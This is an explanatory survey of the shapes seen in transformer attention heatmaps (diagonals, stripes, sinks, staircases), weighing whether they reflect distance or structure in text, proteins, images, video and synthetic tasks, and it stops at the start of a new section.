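# Diagonal Lines, Stripes and Sinks in Transformer Attention Matrices, and What They Encode

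## What an attention matrix shows and which shapes appear in it

A transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models, turns a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) into vectors, one per token, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens by updating the vector at each position with a weighted mix of vectors from other positions. The attention matrix is the table of those weights. Row i gives the weight that token i places on each token j, and each row sums to one.

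When researchers plot these tables as heatmaps, with large weights bright, a few shapes recur across models and texts: a bright diagonal, lines parallel to it, vertical stripes, and staircases. Some of these shapes may reflect relations that the model has detected in its input. Others follow from the arithmetic, and telling them apart requires knowing how the weights are computed.

### How a head arrives at its weights

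The calculation comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer. A layer runs several attention units, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own attention matrix. For every token, the head multiplies the token's current vector by three learned matrices to get three short vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The queries and keys determine the weights that the head uses to mix the values.

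The dot product of token i's query with token j's key gives the logit for that pair, a raw score that is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The softmax function then turns each row of logits into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{s_{il}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j$$

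Here d_k is the number of components in a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the logits from growing so large that training works poorly. For all tokens at once, the head computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V. Token i "attends to" token j when A_ij is large.

Because softmax exponentiates the logits, small differences between logits become large ratios between weights. A logit that is higher by 3 gives a weight about twenty times as large. Adding the same amount to every logit in a row leaves the weights unchanged, so a bright entry means only that a token's logit was high relative to the others in that row. The token may still be a poor match. The weights in each row must also sum to one, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is a good match, which is important for explaining vertical stripes.

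The sums above run only over tokens up to i because of the causal mask. Models that generate text left to right, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, use this mask to set the logit of every later token to minus infinity, so its weight is zero and the upper right triangle of the matrix is empty. BERT, the Google model that researchers inspected by hand in much of the early work, has no causal mask, so its matrices can also have lines above the diagonal.

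After the heads have run, the layer combines their outputs and adds the result to the vector that came in. This addition, called the residual connection, carries each token's own vector forward whatever the attention matrix contains, so a dark diagonal does not mean that a token has lost its own content. Mareček and Rosa (2019) warn in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* that above the first layer, the vector at a word's position already contains material from other words. A bright entry in the column for "dog" shows that a head takes from the vector at that position, which may not be mainly about the dog.

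The formula for the logit doesn't depend on word order, so the model needs position embeddings to supply it. The original transformer used absolute embeddings, which add a pattern to each token's starting vector based on the token's place in the sequence. Vaswani's team built the pattern from sines and cosines, hoping this would make it easy for heads to learn to attend at a fixed distance. Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, instead rotates each query and key by angles proportional to position. The two rotations partly cancel in the dot product, so position affects the logit only through the offset i − j, the distance in tokens between the attending token and the token it attends to. The widely used open model families Llama, Qwen and Gemma all use RoPE.

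### Four shapes in numbers

Take the sentence "The dog chased a cat" as five tokens, and a head with a causal mask. In the invented matrices below, every available token gets a background weight of 0.05 and one token per row gets the rest. A head whose tokens attend to themselves produces the main diagonal, the line at offset 0:

| | The | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | **1.00** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
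| dog | 0.05 | **0.95** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chased | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.90** | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.85** | 0 |
| cat | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.80** |

"The" puts all its attention weight on itself because there are no earlier tokens. "Dog" puts 0.95 on itself and 0.05 on "The". The weight a word puts on itself is 0.90 for "chased", 0.85 for "a" and 0.80 for "cat", and each of these words puts 0.05 on every earlier word. The diagonal line dims towards the bottom only because later rows spread their weight over more tokens. This dimming is a small example of an artefact, a pattern that comes from architecture, normalisation, input layout or plotting rather than from relations in the input.

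Move each bright entry one column to the left and the result is a previous-token line:

| | The | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | **1.00** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | **0.95** | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chased | 0.05 | **0.90** | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.85** | 0.05 | 0 |
| cat | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.80** | 0.05 |

"The" can again attend only to itself. "Dog" attends mostly to "The", "chased" to "dog", "a" to "chased" and "cat" to "a". This pattern forms the simplest sub-diagonal line, a bright line at one fixed offset greater than 0. Several recent papers call such a line a slash. One of them, *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports slashes in Qwen2.5-7B at offsets of 1 and 2 and also beyond 500.

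A third head might send nearly everything to the first token:

| | The | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | **1.00** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | **0.95** | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chased | **0.90** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| a | **0.85** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| cat | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If "The" attends to itself in "The dog chased a cat" and every later token attends mostly to "The", the matrix has a bright vertical stripe in the column for "The". A token that draws heavy attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink, and it is usually the first token. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) found that 57% of all attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token of a sentence.

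In a staircase, short runs of neighbouring tokens share a target, and then the target moves on:

| | The | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | **1.00** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | **0.95** | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chased | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.90** | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.85** | 0 |
| cat | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.80** | 0.05 |

In "The dog chased a cat", "The" and "dog" both attend to "The", "chased" attends to itself, and "a" and "cat" both attend to "a". The vertical bars cover "The dog", "chased" and "a cat", which happen to be the two noun phrases and the verb between them.

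The row for "dog" is identical in the last three matrices because the token before "dog" is also the first token and the start of the phrase. This example has only five tokens, but the same kind of overlap occurs in real text.

*WavePrune* (2026) formally defines how strong a diagonal line must be to count. A head is (Δ, ε, η)-slash-dominant if, among the tokens that have another token Δ places behind them, at least a fraction 1 − η give that token a weight of 1 − ε or more. The previous-token matrix above meets this definition at Δ = 1 and ε = 0.2 for any η, since its four weights range from 0.80 to 0.95. At ε = 0.1, only two of the four rows qualify, so η must be at least 0.5. Much of the older literature used looser thresholds or judged by eye.

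### The catalogues

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, an early open-source tool that displays attention in three ways. One display draws lines from each attending token to its targets, another shows every head of a model as a thumbnail, and a third breaks a head's weights down into the components of its queries and keys. Vig found a GPT-2 head that attends to the previous word. Another head seemed in the line drawing to spread its weight roughly evenly over the preceding words, but the third display showed that the weight fades with distance. That head's queries were nearly the same for every token except the first, which suggests that its attention hardly depended on the words themselves. The shape of a pattern also depends on how it is drawn. The thumbnails connect two columns of tokens with lines, so a head in which each token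 attends to itself appears as horizontal stripes, and a head that attends to the first token appears as a triangle.

Mareček and Rosa drew heatmaps of all 96 heads in each of their translation models for a sample of ten sentences and inspected them by eye. The staircase comes from their paper, where they call it a "balustrade", after the bars of a stair railing. It appeared in about two thirds of the heads. Roughly a fifth of the heads had no pattern they could name. A given head usually kept its pattern from one sentence to the next, so it makes sense to describe a head as diagonal.

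For BERT, the classification that later authors built on is that of Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*. They took versions of the model fine-tuned on standard language tasks, such as recognising paraphrases, and sorted its matrices into five types:

- vertical, mainly attention to the special markers that open the input and separate its parts;
- diagonal, attention to the previous or the following token;
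- vertical and diagonal together;
- block, where tokens attend within their own sentence when the input contains two;
- heterogeneous, everything that varies with the input and has no distinct shape.

Kovaleva's team labelled around 400 matrices by hand, of which 30% were vertical, and trained an image classifier on the labels. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the team then ran it on up to 1,000 examples per task. They thought the heterogeneous type was the most likely to contain linguistic information, and its share ranged from 32% to 61% across tasks. They treated those figures as an upper bound on the share of heads that might capture structure "beyond adjacency and separator tokens". This bound assumes that diagonals and stripes are uninformative, and the team tested that assumption separately for stripes. They had expected some stripes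 to fall on nouns, verbs, subjects or negation words, but almost all the weight was on the special markers.

Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, grouped attention heads by clustering instead of hand labeling. They described each of the 384 heads of BERT-large with 21 numbers: the average weight on the token itself, on four kinds of special token and punctuation, and on tokens in each of 16 distance bands. A standard clustering algorithm, set to find four groups, returned a dense type (26% of heads), a diagonal type (26%), a vertical type (13%) and a mixture of dense and vertical (34%). The features measure only distance and special tokens, so no cluster could have corresponded to grammar.

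Guan's team also zeroed the heads of each type in turn and measured question-answering accuracy. It fell from 82.9% to 81.4% without the vertical heads, to 79.9% without the dense heads, and to 4.6% without the diagonal heads. There are about as many dense heads as diagonal ones, so the number of heads removed does not explain the gap between those two results. The model may therefore need the diagonal heads even if their pattern records only distance.

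Newer catalogues cover larger models and use somewhat different terms. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes re-access patterns (vertical stripes), sequential patterns (diagonals), periodic sequential patterns (several parallel lines at regular spacing) and seasonal patterns, where attention returns at intervals to match a repeating input, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It distinguishes these from retrieval heads, whose attention jumps around the text with no stable shape. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) clustered the heads of StarCoder2, a family of code models, on Java files. Besides diagonals and stripes, they found square structures that they had not seen described before. Their image model could learn the patterns only after they took the logarithm of the weights,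 because a few tokens receive most of the attention, leaving much of the matrix black on an ordinary colour scale.

In *The Geometry of BERT*, Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione (2025) name each shape by its effect on the values. They study a BERT trained to classify SARS-CoV-2 variants from RNA, and for each shape they multiply an idealised attention matrix by the values. A perfect main diagonal is the identity matrix, so every token receives its own value unchanged, which they call an "open gate". A perfect stripe, or "directional gate", gives every token the same single value. A line below the diagonal, or "backward contextual gate", passes on the values shifted by a fixed number of places, and a line above the diagonal is its "forward" counterpart.

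| Shape | Kovaleva and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Bonino and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line on or beside the main diagonal | diagonal | diagonal | open gate; backward or forward contextual gate | sequential |
| Vertical stripe | vertical | vertical | directional gate | re-access |
| Square block | block | no label | cluster head | no label |
| Even spread | no label | dense | closed gate | no label |

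The multiplication is sound, but some names for the shapes are interpretations that go beyond it. Bonino's group calls an even spread a closed gate because they think such a head adds no useful information. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes the output of similar heads in BERT's lower layers as roughly a bag of vectors, a summary of the sentence without its word order. Researchers have also interpreted the main diagonal differently. Mareček and Rosa suggest it may be a way of passing a word's information upwards. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma-3-4B, suggests that diagonal heads may absorb unneeded attention weight, much as sinks do. Both readings in each case describe the same shape, so the picture alone can't show which is right.

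### Distance or relation

A line in an attention matrix can have a sequential explanation, in which it depends on the distance between tokens, or a structural one, in which it depends on relations in the data. (Yang's group uses "sequential" for the diagonal shape itself, whatever its cause.) The previous-token line is the standard candidate for a sequential explanation. Short diagonals in text that repeats itself have a structural explanation. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses the string "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", in which each surname splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that came after it, so it attends from the second "D" to the first "urs" and from the second "urs" to the first "ley". On the heatmap this is a short line parallel to the main diagonal,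 and its offset depends on where the name occurred earlier in the text.

Much of the confusion comes from two meanings of "adjacent". Two tokens are sequence-adjacent if they are next to each other in the token sequence, and graph-adjacent if an edge joins them in the graph, parse tree or molecule that the input describes. Grammatically related words are often next to each other in the sequence. "The dog chased a cat" has four grammatical links: "the" with "dog", "dog" with "chased", "a" with "cat", and "cat" with "chased". A head that always attends to the previous token matches three of them without using any grammatical information.

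Vig and Belinkov computed, for every head in GPT-2, the share of attention that connects grammatically linked words. A previous-token head had the highest share, 0.42, and its weights varied least from one text to another. It scored this high because the previous token in their Wikipedia sentences has a 42% chance of being grammatically linked to the current one. When Kovaleva's team searched BERT for heads that connect verbs with their subjects, the candidates also had diagonal matrices, and the team could not tell whether their attention depended on grammar or only on position.

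Researchers have taken four positions on what the shapes mean. Some hold that the lines reflect structure in the data, such as grammar or the edges of a graph, and that one can recover this structure from the weights. Others hold that diagonal lines reflect distance alone, because the position embedding gives certain offsets more weight almost regardless of the tokens there. A third group holds that sinks and self-attention switch a head off, so a bright first column or main diagonal marks a head that has nothing to pass on. A fourth group thinks attention weights are the wrong thing to interpret, since a weight does not determine how much a token contributes to the output.

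## The view that the lines record structure in the data

The strength of the structural view depends on the kind of data. In English text, a head can look grammatical by accident, as GPT-2's previous-token head did. Proteins are easier to interpret because related tokens can be hundreds of positions apart. In images and video, a line at a fixed offset can itself reflect the structure of the data.

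### Phrases and grammatical links

The staircases that Mareček and Rosa found in translation models looked to them like phrases. The words under one vertical bar often formed a noun phrase or a clause, and bars of different lengths in different heads covered the same words, as if short phrases were nested inside longer ones. To test this impression, they built trees from the bars and compared them with the trees of a standard parser. The procedure had four steps:

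1. In each row, keep the largest weight and set the others to zero.
2. Treat every run of neighbouring tokens with the same target as a candidate phrase. Its score is the average weight in the bar, summed over all heads that contain the same phrase.
3. Rescale the scores so that phrases of each length average 1, because short bars are much more common than long ones.
4. Search for the binary tree with the highest total score.

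For each stretch of words, the search tries every way of splitting it into a left and a right part and keeps the best:

$$S(\text{stretch})=\max_{\text{splits}}\ \tfrac14\big[S(\text{left})+W(\text{left})+S(\text{right})+W(\text{right})\big]$$

Here W is the rescaled score of a phrase, or zero if no bar covers exactly those words. S is the score of the best tree over a stretch of words, and it is 1 for a single word.

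In the invented staircase for "The dog chased a cat", the bar over "The dog" averages 0.975 and the bar over "a cat" averages 0.825, which rescale to 1.08 and 0.92. "Chased" has its own bar. The best tree joins "chased" to "a cat" and then adds "The dog", as in a standard grammatical analysis. This tree scores 0.61, against 0.58 for the tree that joins "The dog" to "chased" first, and it scores higher only because the lower rows of that matrix are dimmer. If the bars were equally bright, the two trees would tie. One head can therefore mark the phrases without showing how they nest. Mareček and Rosa pooled all 96 heads, whose longer bars can break such ties.

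They ran the procedure on 1,000 sentences per language. A phrase counted as correct if it did not cut across any phrase in the parser's tree. The table gives F1 scores in percent. Each language has two scores for trained models because each source language had two target languages.

| Source language | Trained model | Best balanced tree | Untrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.6 and 32.8 | 26.8 | 22.3 |
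| German | 42.6 and 43.6 | 34.8 | 29.3 |
| French | 41.9 and 44.2 | 31.3 | 25.3 |

The trained models beat the untrained ones by at least ten points, so training does produce bars that resemble phrases. It is less clear that the resemblance comes from grammar. The balanced trees repeatedly divide the sentence in half, while Mareček and Rosa describe the English parse trees as "strongly right-branching", meaning that a word tends to combine with everything to its right. The six-point margin in English is therefore over a baseline that suits English badly. The natural comparison is a plain right-branching tree, which uses no information about the words, but they did not include one. The German and French parse trees are flatter and more balanced, so the comparison with balanced trees is fairer there, and the margins are larger, at 8 to 13 points.

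Mareček and Rosa also searched for the subset of heads that gave the best trees. This raised F1 by 3 to 10 points, though they suspected they had overtuned the selection. About a third of the chosen heads came from the first layer, which contains mostly diagonals and short bars. One would expect this if much of the score comes from neighbouring words belonging to the same phrase.

Clark and colleagues dealt with distance more directly. For each of BERT's 144 heads, they took the other word that gets the most weight for a given word as the head's prediction. They checked these predictions against annotated grammatical links in newspaper text. For each grammatical relation, they also report a distance baseline that always predicts the word at a fixed offset, chosen to suit that relation.

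| Relation | Best head (% correct) | Distance baseline (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the", "dog") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb ("cat", "chased") | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Two nouns in a compound | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

For compound nouns, the head is barely more accurate than the rule "look one word along". For direct objects, it is more than twice as accurate as the baseline. Neither distance alone nor the choice of 144 heads can explain a gap that size. But a head that finds objects at several distances from their verbs has bright entries scattered over several offsets, not one straight line. In text, then, the best evidence for structure comes from heads with irregular patterns, because a distance rule can also produce straight lines.

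The same team found a head that links mentions of the same person or thing, such as a name and a later pronoun. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for always choosing the nearest mention and 69% for a set of hand-written rules. These links usually span longer distances than grammatical ones, so distance is a less plausible explanation for the head's behavior.

No single head covered grammar as a whole, so Clark's team also trained a small parser that combined all the heads. It attached 61% of words correctly using only the attention weights. A network given only the words and the distances between them reached 58%, just three points lower. When the parser could also use the words to determine how much each head counted, it reached 77%. This supports the structural view much more strongly, but the parser had to be trained on labelled sentences.

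### Contacts in folded proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, and a protein language model processes the chain as text, with one token per residue. In the cell the chain folds up, and residues that are far apart along it can end up touching. Biologists record these contacts in a contact map, a table with one row and one column per residue and a mark wherever two residues lie within 8 angstroms (less than a millionth of a millimetre) of each other. They usually leave out pairs that are close along the chain, since those are close in space anyway.

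A contact map has the same rows and columns as an attention matrix, so researchers can lay one over the other. Where two stretches of the chain lie side by side and run in the same direction, their contacts form a short line parallel to the main diagonal, similar to the lines in attention matrices. The line's offset depends on how the protein folds, so a head that always attends at one fixed distance would miss it in most proteins.

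Correlated mutations plausibly explain why a model learns contacts without being trained on any structures. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often requires a compensating mutation in the other for the protein to keep its fold. The two positions therefore vary together across related proteins, and a model predicts a hidden residue better if it attends to the residue's contact partner.

Vig and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, tested this on five models trained only on protein sequences. For each head, they took every pair of residues with an attention weight above 0.3 and computed the share of those pairs in contact. The best head scored 44.5% in the weakest model and 63.2% in the strongest, compared with 1.3% for all residue pairs. They counted only contacts at least six positions apart, so a head that attended only to the previous residue would have scored zero. The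 best heads were in the deepest layers. Vig and colleagues called the results "purely associative", meaning they had not shown that the models use these heads to make predictions.

*Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) tests how much of a protein's contact map can be recovered from attention. It compares attention with the Categorical Jacobian, an established method that infers contacts by changing a model's input. The Jacobian method replaces each residue with each of the 19 alternatives and records how the model's predictions change at every other position, which takes about 19L runs of the model for a protein of L residues. Thorstenson's method needs one run. It ranks the heads by how well they match the known contacts of ten proteins, takes the matrices of the top ten heads, makes each symmetric, corrects it for stripes, and then averages them.

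The score is the share of true contacts among the L/2 highest-scoring pairs, counting only pairs at least 24 positions apart. Thorstenson worried that the models might have memorised the test proteins, and so started from 553 structures published after the main models' training data was collected and removed those whose sequences resembled known ones. This left 39 proteins of sufficient length, ten for choosing heads and 29 for the test:

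| Model | Best single head | Ten heads averaged | Categorical Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2-650M | 0.396 | 0.459 | 0.369 |
| ESM-2-3B | 0.347 | 0.463 | 0.369 |
| ProtT5-XL | 0.354 | 0.418 | 0.359 |
| ESM-1b | 0.340 | 0.348 | 0.289 |

The standard Jacobian method doesn't apply to ProtT5-XL, so that model's Jacobian score comes from a variant that measures changes in its internal vectors. The averaged heads scored higher than the Jacobian method in all four models, but these results aren't independent because they use the same 29 proteins. Combining the two methods gave no robust improvement over the heads alone, which suggests that the Jacobian method's thousands of disturbed runs recover little that the selected heads lack.

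The choice of heads mattered more than how Thorstenson combined them. With 50 labelled proteins, a regression with a fitted weight for each head did no better than the plain average. The number of heads needed also varies between models. In the smallest ESM-2 model, the same head was best for more than 65% of proteins, and adding many others made the result worse. In ESM-2-650M, different heads were best for different proteins, so inspecting only the top head would miss many of the contacts.

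On an older benchmark of 200 proteins, both methods scored 30 to 36 points higher. Thorstenson treats this gap as an upper limit on the effect of memorisation, because the newer proteins may also be harder. Earlier scores for reading contacts from language models are therefore probably too high, although attention heads still scored higher than the Jacobian after the filtering. The filter removed similar sequences but not similar folds, so some memorisation may remain.

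The method failed on causal models. In ProGen2-xlarge, which generates proteins from left to right, the best head scored 0.193 on the older benchmark, compared with 0.678 for the best head in ESM-2-650M. Averaging the top heads lowered the score to 0.112, and no head stood out from the rest. The best head in the smaller ProGen2-large scored only 0.033 on a sample of 50 proteins. According to Thorstenson, the method failed because a causal mask hides everything to the right of a residue, which gives the model less opportunity to represent a relation that runs both ways.

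That explanation is plausible but untested. The two ProGen2 models belong to one family and differ from the others in training data and design as well as in the mask. The Jacobian variant that uses internal vectors also failed on both models, with scores of 0.056 and 0.013, so the contacts don't seem to be stored elsewhere in the model in a form this method can detect. Since most current text generators are also causal, the success with proteins may not carry over to them.

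### Grids in images and video

Many image generators cut a picture into square patches and feed them to a transformer row by row. Take a picture that is four patches wide and three high, with the patches numbered in the order in which the model reads them:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Row 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

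In a picture four patches wide, patch 7 has patch 6 on its left and patch 3 above it. The patch above is always four tokens back, so a head that attends to it attends from patch 5 to patch 1, from patch 6 to patch 2, and so on through to patch 12, which attends to patch 8. This forms an unbroken line at offset 4 on a heatmap, or at offset w for a picture w patches wide. The paired patches are a constant distance apart in the sequence, as in a purely positional pattern, but the line also records a real relation, because the patches touch in the picture.

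The left neighbour is one token back for most patches, but patch 5 has no left neighbour, and the token before it, patch 4, is at the far end of the row above. A head that attends to the left neighbour in the image should therefore have gaps in its offset-1 line at patches 5 and 9. The line should be unbroken if the head attends to the previous token in the sequence. *Autoregressive Image Generation with Linear Complexity* (2025) masks the row boundaries in its attention mechanism so that these patches are not treated as neighbours.

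Real image generators show the expected lines. LlamaGen turns a 512 by 512 pixel image into a 32 by 32 grid of tokens, and *Anchor Token Matching* (2025) reports that the model's attention rises at every 32nd token back, where the token is in the same column of an earlier row. *ZipAR* (2024) also found significant attention to the same column of the previous row, and used this to generate parts of several rows at once.

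These observations alone don't rule out that the model would have favoured those offsets anyway. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) came close to a control in *Autoregressive Visual Generation Needs a Prologue*, where they trained image generators of the same size on two kinds of token. One kind came from a grid, with one token per image patch. The other was a list of tokens that each summarise the whole picture and have no position in it. Attention went mainly to the left and upper neighbours with grid tokens but was dispersed with list tokens. The architecture was the same, so the lines must depend on what the tokens represent.

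Zheng and colleagues also kept the grid but trained the tokenizer to produce tokens that are easier to predict from left to right. The pattern of attention to left and upper neighbours largely broke down. A fixed layout is evidently not enough to produce the lines; the tokens also have to be most informative about their neighbours in the picture. The comparison uses heatmaps and doesn't measure how much attention fell on each neighbour, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

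Video adds time as a third dimension. Most video generators lay out the tokens of one whole frame after another, so the same spot in the next frame is one frame's worth of tokens away. *Sparse VideoGen* (2025) divides the attention heads of such models into spatial and temporal heads. Spatial heads attend to tokens in the same frame and nearby frames, which gives square blocks along the diagonal. Temporal heads attend to the same spot in all frames, which gives parallel lines spaced one frame apart.

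The method sorts heads by comparing their outputs, not by how their heatmaps look. For about 1% of the tokens, it computes a head's output three times: with full attention, with only the spatial entries, and with only the temporal ones. The head gets the label whose output is closer to the full result, and the generator then skips the other entries to save time. On CogVideoX-v1.5, this mixture reproduced the original video with a fidelity of 30.0 decibels (higher is closer), compared with 23.2 when all heads were treated as spatial and 23.8 when all were treated as temporal. The two types therefore correspond to a real difference in what the heads output. The procedure assigns every head to one of these two types, so it can't reveal a third.

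*PAROAttention* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) shows that blocks and lines can be the same pattern in a different token order. Its example is a video with 13 frames of 30 by 45 tokens, or 17,550 tokens. A head that attends to the same spot in every frame has lines 1,350 tokens apart, because each frame has 1,350 tokens. Placing the 13 tokens for each spot next to each other turns the lines into blocks. Every token still attends to the same tokens, and the head's output is the same. The shape therefore depends partly on the token order, although the relation behind it is real, and a person who doesn't know the order can't tell from a line what the head connects.

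Researchers disagree about whether the patterns change with the video. *Sparse VideoGen* reports that a head can be spatial for one prompt and temporal for another. *Sparse-vDiT* (2025) describes the patterns as relatively fixed across inputs, and Zhao and colleagues found that the best token order for each head stayed the same across prompts. If a head's lines never change, they record only the layout that videos have in common.

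The lines may also be only roughly straight. *Sparse VideoGen* suggests that attending to the same spot works because most training videos contain slow movement, so an object stays near its place from one frame to the next. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) measured where attention lands in other frames and found that temporal heads follow moving objects and backgrounds more accurately than spatial heads. To follow a moving object, a head has to attend away from the fixed offset, so these heads seem to respond to the content as well as the layout.

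Some evidence suggests that local heads are useful. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) removed a quarter of the heads from models that recognise actions in video. In two of three models, starting with the heads that attend to nearby patches did more damage than starting with those that scored highest for individual importance, and in the third it did about as much. The evidence for temporal heads is weaker. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) tracked every temporal head through nine training runs and found that only a minority became strongly concentrated. It could not establish that this concentration improves the videos.

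### Hidden graphs and a recovered algorithm

The layout of a picture is the same in every training example, so a model can learn it once and store it. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that a small transformer will learn and store the layout even when it is an arbitrary hidden graph.

In this task, the graph gives each position in the sequence at most one earlier position as its parent. Each sequence gets a new random table of transition probabilities, which determines how each token's value depends on its parent's value. The last token is random, and the model has to predict what would follow it. Because the table changes every time, the model must estimate it from the sequence itself by counting which values follow which. To do that, it has to identify which positions are parent and child, and these pairs are the same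 in every sequence.

The trained model solves the task in two layers. In the first layer, each token attends to its parent and copies the parent's value. If the last token is a B, then in the second layer it attends to every position that copied a B and averages the tokens at those positions. That average is the model's estimate of what follows a B.

Nichani and colleagues prove that a token's first-layer attention weight on its parent ends up at 1 − O(1/T) or more, where T is the sequence length. The attention matrix thus approaches the graph's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever an edge joins two positions. If the graph is a chain, every token's parent is the one before it, so the matrix has a sub-diagonal line at offset 1, and the two layers together form an induction head. If the tokens come in question-and-answer pairs, only the answers have parents, so every second row has a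 large entry at offset 1 and the other rows spread their weight evenly. A more complex graph gives scattered points.

The proof explains why training finds the parent. Early on, the push that training gives to the logit for tokens i and j depends on a quantity g, and g is largest for the parent:

$$g_{i,p(i)} = I_{\chi^2}\big(s_i;\,s_{p(i)}\mid\pi\big) \;>\; g_{i,j}\quad\text{for every other } j$$

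The middle term is a form of mutual information that measures how strongly the value of token i depends on the parent's value, given the transition table π. In a chain, the first token affects the third only through the second, and information about the third can be lost along the way but not gained. The second token is therefore a better predictor of the third than the first is. Its logit grows fastest, so the softmax gives it nearly all of the weight.

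The theorem applies to a simplified two-layer transformer that has only attention layers, with most of its weights fixed at zero and its layers trained one after the other. The same solution appeared in experiments without those restrictions on the weights. When positions had two or three parents, the heads divided them up, each learning one parent per position, but Nichani's team has not proved that training always produces this division.

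In the experiments, the model stored the graph in the first-layer weights that compare positions. These grew large, while the weights that involve the tokens' identities stayed small. The head is therefore positional and would attend to the same places whatever the tokens were. It still encodes true structure, because the graph is the same in every sequence. For this task, it is correct to say either that the line records the graph or that it records distance. In English, the grammatical links change with each sentence, so a positional head could at best store the most common arrangement.

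*Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Huang, Jackson and Lee, 2026) uses a problem from pure mathematics to examine a head that has to adapt to each input. Dyck paths are strings of equally many 1s and 0s in which, reading from left to right, the 0s never outnumber the 1s. Each string can be drawn as a path, with 1 as a step up and 0 as a step to the right. The level at each position is the number of 1s so far minus the number of 0s. The zeta map is a known rule that turns each Dyck path into another of the same length.

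They trained a transformer with one encoder layer, one decoder layer and one head per attention unit on paths with 13 steps of each kind, of which there are 742,900. It learned the map almost perfectly. The cross-attention matrix was the most informative. Its rows stand for output steps and its columns for input positions, so a diagonal means that the model attends to later positions in the input as it writes the output.

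Huang and colleagues noticed three patterns in the heatmap. For the first output step, the model attended to the input positions with the highest level. The columns for upward steps stayed dark throughout. After attending to a step to the right, the model often attended next to the following such step, one position along and one level lower, which produced short diagonal runs.

To test whether the patterns mattered, they blocked cross-attention to all the upward steps. Accuracy barely changed, so the dark columns were dispensable at that stage. A linear classifier could predict the level of a position from the encoder's vectors with 84% accuracy, so the vectors contained information about levels that the decoder could use.

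They used these clues to write an explicit procedure called the scaffolding map. It starts at the peaks, where an upward step (1) is followed by a step to the right (0), and works down level by level, reading the positions at each level from right to left. From each peak, one marker moves right along the 0s and another moves left along the 1s, one position per level. For example, the path 110100 has levels 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 and peaks at positions 4 and 2. Reading positions 4 and 2, then 5, 3 and 1, then 6 gives the output 110010. The marker that starts beside the peak at position 4 moves to position 5 and then 6, which is the same kind of rightward movement that appeared in the heatmap.

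Huang's team proved that this procedure gives the zeta map for Dyck paths of every length, up to a convention about which end of the path one reads from. The proof does not depend on the transformer, so the algorithm is correct even if they misinterpreted the attention. Whether the model runs the algorithm is less certain. They call what it does a "fuzzy" version, partly because the levels were only 84% readable, and they warn that attention patterns alone do not prove a mechanism.

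## The view that diagonal lines record distance alone

In a picture or a video, the layout ties some relations to fixed distances, so a diagonal line can record both the relation and the distance. Text has no such layout, though related words tend to be close together. A diagonal line in a text model's attention matrix therefore has a simpler explanation, which is that the head attends to the token a fixed number of positions back, whatever that token is. If that is right, the heatmap should look much the same for a recipe as for a court ruling, and the line would carry no information about either text.

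### Positional heads in translation models

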